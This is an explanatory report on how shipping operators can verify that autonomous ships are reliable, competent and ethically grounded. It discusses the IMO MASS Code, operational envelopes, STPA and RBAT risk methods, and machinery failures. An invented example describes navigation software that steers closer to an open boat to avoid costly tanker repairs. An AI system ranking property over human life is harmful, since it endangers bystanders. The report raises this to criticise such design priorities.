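# How operators can verify that an autonomous ship is reliable, competent and ethically grounded

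## What it means to trust an autonomous ship

An autonomous ship, or maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), is one on which software or people ashore do some of the jobs that an onboard crew would normally do. Few ships are crewless or remotely operated so far, but successful trials are becoming more common, according to *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), an announcement by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes safety rules for shipping.

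A company that wants to put an autonomous ship into service has to find out whether the ship keeps working, whether it copes with the conditions it will meet, and whether the priorities its designers built into it are defensible. The word "trust" can easily blur these three questions together. Evidence that answers one may be useless for the others, so it helps to establish first what trust is, who needs to have it, and in whom or what.

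### What software and people ashore take over

On a conventional cargo ship, the officer on watch looks out of the window and at the radar, works out which vessels are on a collision course, decides what to do and makes the turn. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) divides this kind of work into the same steps: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. A function is autonomous if its designers have built and verified it to determine those actions without human intervention under specified conditions. It is remotely operated if someone operates it from a place outside the ship, called a remote operations centre.

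A ship with better automation is a MASS only if the technology augments or replaces functions that onboard crew would otherwise perform. "Augment" is a broad term, and in practice much depends on the Administration, the government of the state whose flag the ship flies. The Code applies where the Administration finds that complying with the other applicable rules would be impracticable or insufficient.

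IMO lists four sub-functions of navigation: voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and the execution and monitoring of the route. Any of them may be autonomous or remotely operated while people on board do the rest. The Code calls such an arrangement a mode of operation, meaning the condition under which the ship's functions run, whether autonomous or remotely operated, and with or without persons on board. The mode can change during a voyage. A ship might leave harbour under remote control and switch to autonomous navigation in open water.

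Much writing on the subject instead sorts ships by "degrees of autonomy". Legal 500's *Autonomous Ships, Emerging Risks* (2026), for example, credits IMO with four degrees but lists five, from degree zero, where seafarers run everything, to degree four, where the ship's operating system makes its own decisions. The four-degree scheme predates the Code and comes from a scoping exercise in which IMO examined how its existing rules would apply to autonomous ships. *Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels* (Conceição, Sousa and colleagues, 2023) cites IMO's 2021 report on that exercise as the source of the scheme. The definitions IMO adopted in 2026 classify functions by mode of operation. This is more useful to an operator because no single degree describes a ship whose software avoids collisions while people ashore look after the engine and two seafarers on board handle the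 mooring lines.

The industry also seems to be heading towards mixed arrangements of this sort. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, observes that attention has moved from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported operation. The best-known example, the Yara Birkeland, is an 80-metre electric container ship that has carried fertiliser in Norway since 2022. In Japan, the second stage of the national MEGURI 2040 project has run trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

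### Who has to decide

"The operator" here means the company that runs the ship, together with the people through whom it acts. Those people face different decisions.

The company decides whether to take the ship into service. It has months to decide, and it can demand design documents and test results from its suppliers. Because it has a financial interest in accepting the ship, it has reason to write down beforehand what results would lead it to refuse.

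The master decides whether to trust the ship on a particular voyage. Under the MASS Code, every ship should have a human master whatever its mode of operation, and only one at a time, though several may succeed one another on the same voyage. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. The navigation system should not be able to use a voyage plan, or a change to one, until the master has approved it. The master has to consider the current weather, traffic and any broken equipment, which can make it wrong to sail even if the company was right to accept the ship.

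A remote operator, working from a remote operations centre, decides from minute to minute whether to let the software carry on. IMO expects this person to be able to interpret the system's outputs, check its decisions and override it, and to be prepared at all times to take over the autonomous functions. The Code also provides that remote operators should have ample time and enough information to do this, but testing is needed to establish whether they do.

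Crews of fishing boats, ferries and yachts will also depend on the ship's behaviour, though they never agreed to this and have no access to its test reports. The operator is in effect deciding on their behalf whether to trust the ship.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in engineering*, by Philip Nickel, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, defines trust roughly as the expectation that someone will keep their commitments and meet certain standards. Trustworthiness is the disposition to perform as others can reasonably expect. The remote operator or the company does the trusting, but trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever they depend on, so either can exist without the other.

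Reliance is also distinct from trust. Relying on a collision-avoidance system means letting it make the turn. People can rely on a system they do not trust, for instance because the alternative is worse, and they can say they trust a system without relying on it. In a study by Conceição and colleagues, the mostly naval participants expressed a fairly favourable view of autonomous ships, but those in the simulator kept farther away from them than from crewed ships.

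People can trust a system more or less than it deserves, so simply increasing trust is the wrong aim. Nickel holds that one person should trust another only to the extent that the other is trustworthy. Applied to an autonomous ship, this is calibrated trust, which means trusting the ship as much as its demonstrated trustworthiness warrants. The ship may be more trustworthy than anyone has shown, but an operator has no sound basis for relying on that possibility.

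Operators have to calibrate their trust to specific conditions. Suppose a system handles 99 out of 100 crossing encounters correctly in clear weather and 91 out of 100 in fog, but a remote operator believes it handles 95 out of 100 correctly in any weather. If half of all encounters take place in fog, that belief is correct on average, but too high for fog and too low for clear weather. The operator will tend to step in too late in fog, and in clear weather will interrupt manoeuvres that were going well, with each interruption creating another chance to make a mistake. In *Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation she gave as a scientist at the certification company DNV GL, Lera St.Clair (2019) makes the general point that trust in complex systems is not all-or-nothing. The company does eventually have to decide whether to approve a ship, but it can limit that approval to clear weather.

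### Three bases for trust and three questions

The standard view in human factors research is that trust in an automated system should depend on three things, usually labelled performance, process and purpose. John Lee and Katrina See distinguished them in a 2004 article. Performance is what the system does and how well it does it. Process is how it works, and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use matches what they intended. The psychologist Moritz Körber later turned the model into a questionnaire, from which Conceição and colleagues take three closely parallel dimensions: reliability and competence, understandability and predictability, and the intention of the developers.

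An operator can get from these bases to the three questions, though they don't match one to one. Körber treats reliability and competence as a single dimension, since someone at the controls experiences both as a system that does its job. A company collecting evidence needs to separate them. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated time under stated conditions, and it is assessed from running hours and failures. Competence is the ability to handle correctly the range of situations in which the ship will sail, so the evidence has to show how the system performs across varied situations. For example, a radar that has run for 10,000 hours without a fault may still be unable to detect a kayak.

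Process bears mainly on competence. Nobody can test every situation at sea, so confidence about the untested ones has to come partly from knowing how the system reaches its decisions. Purpose leads to the third question, normative grounding, which covers the rules, duties and value judgements behind the design's priorities and the reasons that justify them. Here an operator has to go somewhat further than the psychological model, because developers with good intentions may still have set priorities that they could not defend to the people affected. Lera St.Clair comes close to this when she argues that trust in autonomy requires assessing the technology's goals and purpose as well as its technical robustness.

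A ship can be reliable and competent without being ethically grounded. In an invented example, a cargo ship's navigation system has run for a year without a fault. In testing, it has followed the international collision regulations in every encounter and has never passed another vessel at less than 300 metres, the limit set by the company. One day the ship has to pass between a tanker and an open boat carrying four anglers, which lie 1,000 metres apart. It passes 650 metres from the tanker and 350 metres from the boat. Both distances are above the company's limit, so no test has failed. The company asks why the ship gave the tanker more room, and the supplier explains that the software weighs each possible collision by the likely cost of repairs. Because a tanker costs more to repair than an open boat, the software steers the ship closer to the boat, even though a collision with the boat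 would be more likely to kill people.

The same track might be defensible on other grounds, such as the damage an oil spill would do. Repair cost is a poor reason for choosing it, and will produce worse results in untested encounters. More running hours would never have revealed the problem, and although more encounters might have shown a pattern, the company would still have had to ask for the reason and judge it.

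### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers would object to talk of trusting a ship, because they think trust takes more than an expectation of good performance. Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust* helped bring the subject into modern philosophy. Writers after her often distinguish trust from reliance by what happens when things go wrong. A person whose trust fails has been let down or betrayed, while a person whose reliance fails is merely disappointed. A ship that turns the wrong way has betrayed nobody, because it made no promise and could not take anyone's dependence on it into account.

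Nickel calls the weaker attitude strategic reliance. A driver crossing a bridge relies on it to hold the car's weight without supposing that the bridge ought to take this reliance into account or is committed to any standard. If autonomous ships are like bridges, then "calibrated trust" in them is only a good estimate of a probability, and the third question seems out of place because a bridge has no reasons to give.

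The usual reply is that trusting a machine means trusting the people responsible for it. On this account, engineers "stand behind" what they design. Nickel's example is the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge, which killed dozens of workers. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had extended cantilever construction beyond the range in which it had been used before, without sufficient testing. The disaster shook public confidence in Cooper and the engineering profession, but people did not feel betrayed by the steel. Lera St.Clair argues similarly about autonomous systems. In her view, morality is a human attribute that nobody can transfer to a machine, and people always design, build, run and check the machine.

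Nickel himself finds two problems with this reply. First, the user does not depend on the engineer to perform the particular action. A remote operator may need the software to make a turn at three in the morning, while the engineer who wrote it is asleep. Second, the reply applies equally well to buses and bannisters, so it does not explain why anyone should talk about trust in automation in particular.

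The second of these need not worry an operator. It would be a good thing if the people behind an autonomous ship owed the public the same kind of answer as the people behind a bridge. The first is stronger, but it seems to be a reason to distinguish reliance from trust rather than to give one of them up. The operator relies on the ship, and track records and tests can justify that reliance. Trust is directed at people, and it requires that identifiable people have committed themselves to a standard and can be made to explain what they did.

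That last condition is harder to meet than it was in Cooper's day. Nickel notes that after the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the collapse of the motorway bridge in Genoa, people seem to have distrusted companies and government oversight bodies instead of, or as well as, engineers. An autonomous ship may have a software supplier, a shipyard, a certifying body, an owner and an Administration behind it, each able to shift responsibility to another. IMO addresses part of this problem in the software chapter of the MASS Code, under which software should be auditable and traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. An operator who cannot find out who chose the repair-cost weights in the example above has nobody to trust on that point.

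Nickel does not stop at the engineers. He thinks that complex automation can itself be an object of trust in a thin sense, comparable to the trust people have in institutions, because people judge it by standards that make no sense for a bridge: whether it has represented the scene correctly, say, or drawn the right inference. A company can leave that dispute open. More useful to it are the two conditions that he proposes for well-grounded trust in an automated agent, which he offers as hypotheses and not as settled theory:

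- If the user knew and reflected on the reasons that influenced the system, the user would recognise their relevance and strength.
- The user has seen the system do the task adequately, or has other good support for expecting that it can.

The second condition covers reliability and competence, and the first is nearly the same as the question of normative grounding. Nickel gives the example of recruitment software that ignores applicants' sex and age in order to be fair. A recruiter who believes that fairness requires affirmative action, and therefore attention to sex and age, could not endorse the software's reasons, however well it ran. The company with the repair-cost weights is in the same position.

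According to Nickel, Baier proposed a test like the first condition but rejected the second as a general requirement, because children are often right to trust without evidence. Nickel keeps the second condition for adults, and particularly for professionals. A shipping company has even less excuse for trusting without evidence. Nickel's condition is too lenient for such a company in one respect, because he accepts the favourable judgement of knowledgeable peers as sufficient support. Another owner's recommendation is weak support when the company can insist on test results.

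### Verification and validation

The MASS Code calls the testing that produces such support verification and validation. IMO defines verification as testing and evaluation to prove that the ship and its systems meet the technical requirements at a particular stage of development. Validation is testing and evaluation to prove that they are effective, dependable and safe during real-world operations, and that they satisfy the technical requirements in normal, abnormal and adverse conditions.

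Suppose a specification requires the ship's cameras to detect a five-metre boat at one nautical mile in clear daylight. Engineers test the cameras under those conditions, the cameras detect the boat in every run, and verification is complete. In service, the ship meets most small boats at dusk, in rain, when they are lying low in the swell. Validation has to establish whether the cameras detect those boats. If they do not, the cameras still meet their specification, and the specification is at fault. A file full of passed verification tests can therefore mislead, because it shows that the builders met the specification without showing whether the specification was right.

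Under the Code, testing should include simulation and cover components, their integration and whole systems. Remote operators should take an active part in validation, in realistic scenarios, before the ship gets its certificates.

Neither definition directly covers the third question. The ship that favoured the tanker could pass verification because it met every stated requirement. On most readings it could also pass validation, because it was effective and had hurt nobody. The Code's chapter on software aims at software that is "reliable, trustworthy, safe and secure", but the Code's chapter of definitions does not include "trustworthy". Operators who want to check a ship's normative grounding will have to write their own test for it.

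### The standing of the MASS Code

The Code is a set of recommendations that IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted at its 111th session, held from 13 to 22 May 2026. The committee invited governments to give effect to it on 1 July 2026. The Code covers cargo ships that fall under the first chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on the safety of life at sea, and their remote operations centres. It does not cover passenger ships (including autonomous ferries), high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships on non-commercial service. The committee also invited governments to apply the Code as far as practicable to cargo ships of less than 500 gross tonnage.

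IMO plans to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's record of the May session, several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

Before then IMO wants an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies report how the voluntary Code works in practice. The committee agreed in May to establish one, but its working group did not have time to discuss how to run it. That task went to the committee's next session, along with the design of a reporting template and a data repository. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), the letter of invitation, schedules that session for 14 to 18 December 2026, so these questions were still open at the beginning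 of December. A company that puts a cargo ship into service in the meantime is still bound by SOLAS and the other mandatory conventions, but has to follow the MASS Code only as far as its flag state chooses to apply it.

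## Setting the limits of use and the safety standard

Suppose a supplier reports that its collision-avoidance system handled 500 test encounters correctly. That number is of little use to a company that does not know the conditions in which the supplier claims the system can operate. The tests may be sufficient for a sheltered fjord in daylight, but all 500 may have been too easy to support a claim about the North Sea in winter. A failure rate also cannot be judged without knowing the conditions it applies to.

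Classification societies write technical rules for ships and survey ships against them. *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)*, a position paper from their international association, IACS, describes the lack of specific requirements for the hardware and software of autonomous systems as the main barrier to developing autonomous ships. Without such requirements, nobody can clearly define verification and validation or carry them out properly. The MASS Code only partly fills this gap because it is goal-based. It sets out aims and principles but leaves most of the figures to the company and the Administration, so the company has to start by writing down its own figures.

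### An invented ship

This example uses assumed figures. A coastal container ship, 90 metres long and 15 metres wide, sails at 12 knots on a 60-nautical-mile route between two ports, so each passage takes 5 hours. It makes 12 passages a week, or 624 passages and 3,120 hours under way a year.

Nobody is on board during a passage. Software navigates the ship, and one operator in a remote operations centre supervises only this ship. The master works from the same centre. Near one of the ports, the route runs for two nautical miles through a dredged channel 200 metres wide. Fishing boats, ferries, yachts and, in summer, kayaks use the same water.

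### From the concept of operations to the contingency plans

The concept of operations describes the ship, what it is for and how people and software will run it. IMO treats it as the base document for every step of the approval process. IMO's suggested outline covers the ship's purpose and technical characteristics, the limits of use, the remote operations centre, the people involved and any departures from existing rules. The company has to re-evaluate the document whenever hardware, software, operation or management changes. If the company in the example gave its remote operator a second ship to supervise, the concept of operations would change even if the first ship stayed the same. IMO uses a similar case to show when an Administration may need to review its approval.

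The operational envelope is the part of the concept of operations that describes what the whole ship can and cannot safely do. It covers the area of operation, the environment, the traffic, the communications and the division of work between people and systems. It also has to cover foreseeable breakdowns, since a ship with one broken radar may need tighter limits than a ship with two working ones. A short version for the invented ship might look like this:

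| Condition | Assumed limit | How the ship measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Mean speed of up to 15 metres per second | Anemometer on the mast, averaged over ten minutes |
| Waves | Significant height (the average of the highest third) of up to 2.5 metres | Estimate from the ship's own motion, checked against a wave buoy |
| Visibility | At least 1 nautical mile | Visibility sensor on the mast |
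| Traffic | No more than 10 vessels within 6 nautical miles | Radar, cameras and a receiver for other ships' identification signals |
| Connectivity | At least one working link to the remote operations centre, with no interruption longer than 30 seconds | Test message every five seconds |

The table has a third column because a limit on sea conditions or traffic is useless if no sensor can measure it. "Moderate seas" is an obvious example, but some of the limits in the table have the same weakness less obviously. The visibility sensor measures the fog at the mast, not the fog bank two miles ahead. The traffic limit counts only the vessels the ship has detected, so a ship with worse sensors will count fewer vessels and stay within its limit more often. A company can avoid this problem with limits that need no sensor, such as a ban on autonomous passages through the harbour approach on summer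 weekends.

Setting each limit separately also allows the ship to sail when every condition is at its limit at once. This envelope permits a passage in 15 metres per second of wind, 2.5-metre waves and one mile of visibility, with ten other vessels nearby. If nobody at the company believes the ship could cope with that, the envelope needs another rule, perhaps halving the permitted traffic whenever visibility falls below three miles.

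Each system on the ship also has its own operational design domain, the range of conditions in which that system works as intended. IMO expects the company to base each domain on a risk assessment, and the system to be able to detect whether it is operating within its domain. The ship's envelope can be wider than some of these domains. For example, if the cameras need at least two miles of visibility to work as intended, they are outside their domain at one and a half miles. The ship is still inside its envelope provided the company has shown that the other sensors are sufficient, perhaps at a lower speed.

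A task allocation summary then sets out who or what does each job in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. It should let the Administration judge how much work the people involved will have. Gaps are likely to appear in emergencies. If a fire alarm goes off in the invented ship's engine room, the software might shut the ventilation and release the extinguishing gas, the remote operator might call the coastguard, and the master might decide where to take the ship. Unless the summary assigns these jobs, two people may do the same one while another is left undone.

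The last two documents cover what happens when the ship can't stay inside its envelope. A fallback state is a condition chosen in advance for that case, such as holding position or lying at anchor. The company must define when the ship enters the state, what it does there and how it gets out, and must be able to test all of this. The state must not carry an intolerable risk, and the risk assessment may show that the ship needs more than one independent fallback state available at any time. Contingency plans cover what people do if the fallback state fails too. The limits, fallback states and contingency plans go into the record attached to the ship's safety certificate.

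### One fault, three states

Following one fault is the easiest way to see the difference between a degraded state, a fallback state and an unsafe state. On the invented ship, the cables for the mobile-network link and the satellite link run through one junction box on the mast, and water gets into it.

- **10:00, degraded state.** The mobile link fails, and the satellite link takes over. One system is outside its design domain, but the ship is still inside its envelope and carries on.
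- **10:20, fallback state.** The satellite link fails as well. After 30 seconds without contact the ship is outside its envelope, so the software slows it down and holds it in position in open water.
- **11:30, unsafe state.** The wind rises to 17 metres per second, which is more than the thrusters can hold against, and the ship starts to drift towards the shore. It is now outside its envelope and no longer in its fallback state. The company activates a contingency plan and sends a tug.

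The company should assess the ship's move into the fallback state as well as the fallback state itself. If the ship takes four minutes to slow down steadily from 12 knots, it travels about 740 metres in that time, on top of the 185 metres it covered in the 30 seconds before the software reacted. During those four minutes it has left its envelope but has not yet reached its fallback state. On a literal reading of IMO's definitions, it may already be in an unsafe state, because something could be in its way.

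The IMO Code is not quite consistent in how it names continued operation at reduced performance. Its chapter on system design describes this as a fallback state, but under its chapter on operational context it would be a degraded state as long as the ship stays inside its envelope. The second usage is better for an operator because the master can tell from the name of the state whether the voyage may continue.

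### Finding hazards with STPA

A company can set sensible limits only if it knows what could go wrong. A list of hazards copied from a similar crewed ship, with the lines about the crew deleted, may cover engine and steering failures, but it will not include the loss of the link or a remote operator acting on a camera picture that is ten seconds old. It will also leave out jobs that crews do but nobody has listed. When IACS reviewed its own resolutions in 2017, it found 191 that require people on board.

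System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is one way to build the list from scratch, and IMO includes the STPA handbook among its references for risk assessment. STPA concentrates on unsafe interactions between components, as *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) explains, while traditional methods such as fault tree analysis concentrate on component failures. This matters for software because an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers intended. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) notes that STPA includes such scenarios. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) applies a security variant of the method to the control of a ship's ballast tanks.

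The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next they draw the control structure, which shows each controller, the commands it can issue and the feedback it receives. A controller also has a process model, which is the information it holds about what it controls and the surroundings. The analysts then look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that cause a hazard in some context. Finally, they work out how each one could occur and write constraints to prevent it.

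For the invented ship, take the loss to be a grounding that spills fuel, and the hazard to be that the ship leaves the dredged channel. The controller is the navigation software, and the command is "stop and hold position", which the software issues when the link has been down for 30 seconds. According to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), a control action can be unsafe in four ways. Applied to this command, they give:

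- **Provided in the wrong context:** the software stops the ship in the channel, and the wind pushes it onto the bank.
- **Not provided when needed:** the link fails in open water, and the ship sails on at 12 knots with nobody supervising it.
- **Wrong timing:** the software issues the command too late, after the ship has passed the last safe place to wait outside the channel.
- **Wrong duration:** the software releases the ship as soon as the link returns, before the remote operator has understood the situation.

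In open water, the ship can turn its bow into the wind and hold position in winds of up to 15 metres per second. In the channel, it has to lie lengthwise, and its side thrusters can hold it against a crosswind of only 8 metres per second. Whether a command to stop is safe depends on the ship's location, the wind speed and whether another vessel is following close behind. Each of these variables has two possible values, so there are eight contexts to check. Stopping is hazardous in the three where the ship is in the channel with a strong crosswind, a vessel close behind, or both.

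The analysts can also work out how much time would be available to react. A ship 15 metres wide in the middle of a 200-metre channel has about 92 metres of water on either side. If it drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it reaches the edge in about three minutes.

Once the link is down, an accident can happen without any component failing. The programmers may have written the rule for open water and made the state of the link its only condition, so the software's process model doesn't include channels. Or the software may account for wind, but a stack of containers may shelter the anemometer, so that it reads 6 metres per second when the true speed is 10.

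One constraint is therefore that losing the link must not stop the ship between the channel buoys. The ship should instead continue at 6 knots to a waiting area beyond them. Another is that the ship may enter the channel only when both links are working. This is an improvement, but the channel takes 20 minutes at 6 knots, so the ship could be under way for up to 20 minutes with nobody able to intervene. The company has replaced one hazard with another and needs to know which is worse. STPA does not rank hazards, and it can't prove that the analysts have found all of them.

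### Counting independent layers with RBAT

Between August 2020 and December 2024, the certification company DNV developed the risk-based assessment tool (RBAT) for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), which wanted a method to help national administrations analyse early designs of autonomous ships. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) sets out its 19 steps. The search for hazards resembles STPA. For each function, analysts combine eight guidewords, such as "not provided" and "too early/late", with six kinds of cause, giving 48 combinations. They then set aside those that have no effect on safety or duplicate others.

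Unlike most risk assessment, RBAT needs no estimates of how likely failures are. Risk is usually calculated by multiplying the probability of an event by its consequences. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session of the International Maritime Organization's Maritime Safety Committee* (2023), a draft paper that proposed RBAT to IMO, argues that the usual method is hard to apply to autonomous ships because there is too little statistical data. It is particularly hard to apply to software, because a mistake in a specification may cause trouble only under a rare combination of inputs, and there are too many combinations to test. Installing a second copy of the software does not help, because the copy contains the same mistake. *RBAT Part 3 Final Report* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024) lists not needing probability estimates among RBAT's strengths.

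Analysts rate how severe the worst outcome would be, how much the ship is exposed to the conditions that make it possible, and how effective the protective measures are. Severity depends partly on the restrictions in the envelope. In an example from Kvinnesland and colleagues, a speed limit of 5 knots makes a collision with another ship in harbour unlikely to kill anyone, but a collision with a small craft still could.

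Exposure is low if the condition lasts for less than 1% of the operating time in a phase of the voyage, medium from 1% to 10%, and high above 10%. At 12 knots, the invented ship spends 10 minutes of its 300-minute passage in the channel, or 3.3%, so its exposure to narrow water is medium. If the analysts treat the channel as a separate phase, the figure becomes 100% and the exposure is high, although the ship and the channel are the same. The company should ask how the analysts divided the voyage and whether a different division would change the result.

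The rating for protective measures depends on how many of them are independent. If a system can only detect and correct its own faults, the rating is at most "moderate". One effective independent measure raises it to "medium", two to "high", three to "very high" and four to "extremely high". Each measure has to work regardless of what caused the problem, even if the measures before it had no effect.

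Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which measures count as independent. Analysts have to look for shared components, surroundings, requirements, designs, and services such as electrical power. The invented ship's two links share a junction box, so they are not independent. Two satellite positioning receivers from different makers may also fail together, because the makers worked from similar requirements. Analysts also cannot count more measures than there are independent ways of detecting the problem. A remote operator who has five ways to stop the ship, but only one camera picture that would reveal the danger, counts as one measure.

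Kvinnesland and colleagues illustrate this with a ship that has no valid voyage plan and might run aground. They nominate three protective measures. The navigation system can take evasive action when a separate grounding and collision avoidance system warns it, the remote operator can notice the danger on the camera or radar, and the electronic chart can raise an alarm. They count only the first two, because a single cause might disable both the avoidance system and the chart alarm. They also leave out joystick control, direct control of the thrusters and emergency shutdown, which help only once somebody has noticed a problem. They rate the protection "high" and the remaining risk "medium". These ratings hold only if faults cannot spread between the voyage-planning and navigation software through shared memory or processors, and somebody has to check this on the real ship.

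The same reasoning can be applied to the invented ship when it loses its link and stops in the channel. The company might nominate these measures:

| Nominated measure | Does it count as independent? |
|---|---|
| The navigation software checks its position against the chart | No. It is part of the system that gave the command |
| A separate controller, with its own echo sounder and position receiver, gets the ship moving along the channel again | Yes |
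| The remote operator sees the drift and takes over | No. The link is down |
| A tug comes out from the port in 40 minutes | No. The ship reaches the bank in about three |

Four measures on paper have become one, and the protection rates as "medium".

Counting layers is a crude way to measure protection. Two independent measures that each fail once in 10 demands will together fail about once in 100, yet they raise the rating by two levels. A single measure that fails once in 1,000 demands protects the ship better but raises the rating by only one level. Kvinnesland and colleagues partly allow for this. For example, they would let an emergency stop count for two levels if the company can show that the stop meets a demanding grade of a machinery safety standard. Analysts must still make a yes-or-no judgement about whether to count a measure at all, and they may have to make it before anyone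 has chosen the equipment.

The three ratings together give a risk level. The company has to reduce a high risk whatever the cost and a medium risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but it can leave a low risk alone. Kvinnesland and colleagues expect many medium results, since independent measures are often scarce. In those cases, they suggest imagining the same problem on a ship with a normal crew. If the two situations are equivalent, the risk may be acceptable.

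### "Expected of a conventional ship"

That comparison comes close to the standard in the MASS Code. IMO asks for a level of safety "expected of a conventional ship" but does not quantify it. The company has to agree detailed criteria with the Administration, and the same ship could pass or fail depending on how they interpret the phrase.

Operators first have to choose which conventional ships to compare the autonomous ship with. An average over all cargo ships includes old and badly run ones, so it is easier to match than the record of a new ship with a good crew. The word "expected" suggests that IMO means the standard regulators hold ships to, which may be higher than the average ship achieves. The fairest comparison is probably with a well-run crewed ship of the same size on the same route, because that is the ship the autonomous one would replace.

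The choice of which accidents to count can matter even more. An autonomous ship with nobody on board can't injure its crew, so total deaths can fall even if the danger to everyone else rises. Suppose that in 1,000 years of service, crewed ships of a certain type would cause eight deaths on board and two on other vessels, while autonomous ships would cause none on board and six on other vessels. Total deaths would fall from ten to six, but the risk to people on other vessels would triple. The wording of the Code does not rule this out. Its opening paragraph on risk assessment mentions persons on board, the environment and the safety of the ship, but not people on other vessels. The provisions on fallback states do cover harm to human life and to other ships. An operator should assess the risk to people outside the ship separately.

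The unit of measurement makes a difference as well. Assume that a conventional cargo ship on longer routes spends 5,000 hours a year at sea, makes 100 voyages and has one serious accident in 100 years. Three ways of applying its record to the invented ship give very different allowances:

| Basis of comparison | Conventional ship's rate | Allowance for the invented ship |
|---|---|---|
| Per ship per year | 0.01 | One accident in 100 years |
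| Per hour at sea | 0.000002 | One accident in about 160 years |
| Per voyage | 0.0001 | One accident in about 16 years |

The per-voyage allowance is ten times as large as the per-hour one, because the invented ship's voyages are one-tenth as long. Neither is obviously right, because some dangers, such as fire, grow with the hours under way, while others arise mostly in harbour approaches and so grow with the number of voyages. Comparing the ship with a crewed one that makes the same 624 passages a year largely avoids the problem, since both then have the same hours under way and the same number of voyages.

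The fairest comparison has the least data. Worldwide records contain many accidents but mix very different ships and waters, while the records for a single route may contain one accident or none. Calculating an accident rate also requires the total number of hours or voyages over the same period, which a list of accidents does not include.

The autonomous ship's own record will also take a long time to show how safe it is. If its true rate is one serious accident in 100 years, it has a 99% chance of getting through its first year without one. If the ship is ten times as dangerous, the chance is still about 90%. Accident data can show roughly how common different kinds of accident are, but not that one new ship is as safe as the ship it replaces, so the operator also needs test results and calculated failure rates for individual systems.

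Kvinnesland and colleagues propose comparing autonomous and crewed ships one situation at a time, which needs less data. This works best for problems that both ships can have, such as an engine failure near the shore, because analysts can ask what a crew would do and how long it would take. It works less well for the loss of the remote link, which has no real counterpart on a crewed ship. The result also depends on the crew the analysts imagine, since a tired officer alone on watch at four in the morning is easier to match than an alert team of three.

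A company can remove much of the ambiguity by writing the standard out in full. For the invented ship it might read: "In collisions, groundings and contacts with fixed objects, the ship is no more likely to kill or seriously injure people outside it than a well-run crewed ship of the same size making the same 624 passages a year." A similar sentence would deal with pollution. It is still hard to prove that a ship meets such a standard, but the people who write the verification and validation plan can use it to decide what evidence to look for. The company should agree the standard with the Administration before testing starts, while nobody knows which wording would suit the results.

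## Checking the reliability of machinery, software and communications

Machinery on a crewed ship can break down fairly often without harming anyone, because the crew can repair it or work around it. An uncrewed ship has to finish its passage with whatever still works. An operator checking its reliability should therefore examine the jobs that onboard engineers used to do before looking at failure rates.

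### Repairs that nobody on board will make

According to *JIP Autonomous Shipping* (van den Broek, 2019), a study for the Dutch research organisation TNO, a ship's engineers handle its maintenance schedules and troubleshoot faults. *The MASS Code* (Ramidi, 2026), an opinion article by a specialist in ship operations, mentions that experienced engineers also notice unusual vibrations, smells, leaks or changes of temperature on their rounds. Sensors can detect some of these signs if the right ones are fitted in the right places.

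Crews also limit the damage after a breakdown. In October 2023, a generator engine on a passenger ship moored in Portland, Maine, threw out parts and started a fire. The crew closed off the engine room's ventilation, after which the fire went out by itself, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Diesel Generator Engine Failure aboard Passenger Vessel Ocean Navigator*. The failure seriously injured a crew member near the engine, who would not have been there on an uncrewed ship. After a similar failure on a supply vessel, the crew took temperature readings every 30 minutes (NTSB, *Diesel Generator Engine Failure aboard Offshore Supply Vessel Ocean Intervention*, 2021). Six hours after the first reading, the chief engineer and two firefighters entered the engine room and found a connecting rod that had broken out of the engine. Without suitable instruments,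 a remote operator could not have told whether the fire danger was over.

It is hard to say how often a ship needs this kind of help, because when an engineer prevents a breakdown by tightening a leaking joint, accident records contain nothing about it. Van den Broek similarly argues that the 70 to 80% of accidents attributed partly to human error do not show that autonomous ships will be safer, unless someone also knows how many near-disasters crews have averted. Failure rates for machinery have the same flaw, because a pump that fails once in 10,000 hours on crewed ships has engineers looking after it.

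A company can collect some of the missing data itself. Suppose it runs a crewed ship with the same machinery on the invented ship's route for three months, or 156 passages, and asks the engineers to log all the work they do on the machinery under way. Of the 39 jobs they log, 30 could have waited until port, a remote operator could have done six, and three needed someone on board. At that rate, the uncrewed ship would face about 12 such problems a year. These figures are assumed, but the method costs little, and the three jobs would show which parts need a backup or a better design.

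### Small faults on the Mayflower

The Mayflower Autonomous Ship, an uncrewed 15-metre research vessel, twice ran into trouble of this kind. The marine research organisation ProMare ran the project with IBM. The vessel set out across the Atlantic on 15 June 2021 and lost power and speed two days later. IBM's *The Mayflower Autonomous Ship Project* (2021) gives the cause as a fracture in the flexible metal coupling between the generator and its exhaust. The team on shore concluded that it could not repair the generator without people on board. The vessel turned back, sailed for 30 hours, slowed to about 3 knots and then loitered to save power for its communications until a support boat reached it.

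The Mayflower had two sources of electricity, a generator and solar panels. In that week's bad weather, the panels could not supply enough power to continue the journey, though on a diagram they might have looked like a backup. ProMare's president told Professional Mariner that the failure of this "small, commercially available component" was unforeseen.

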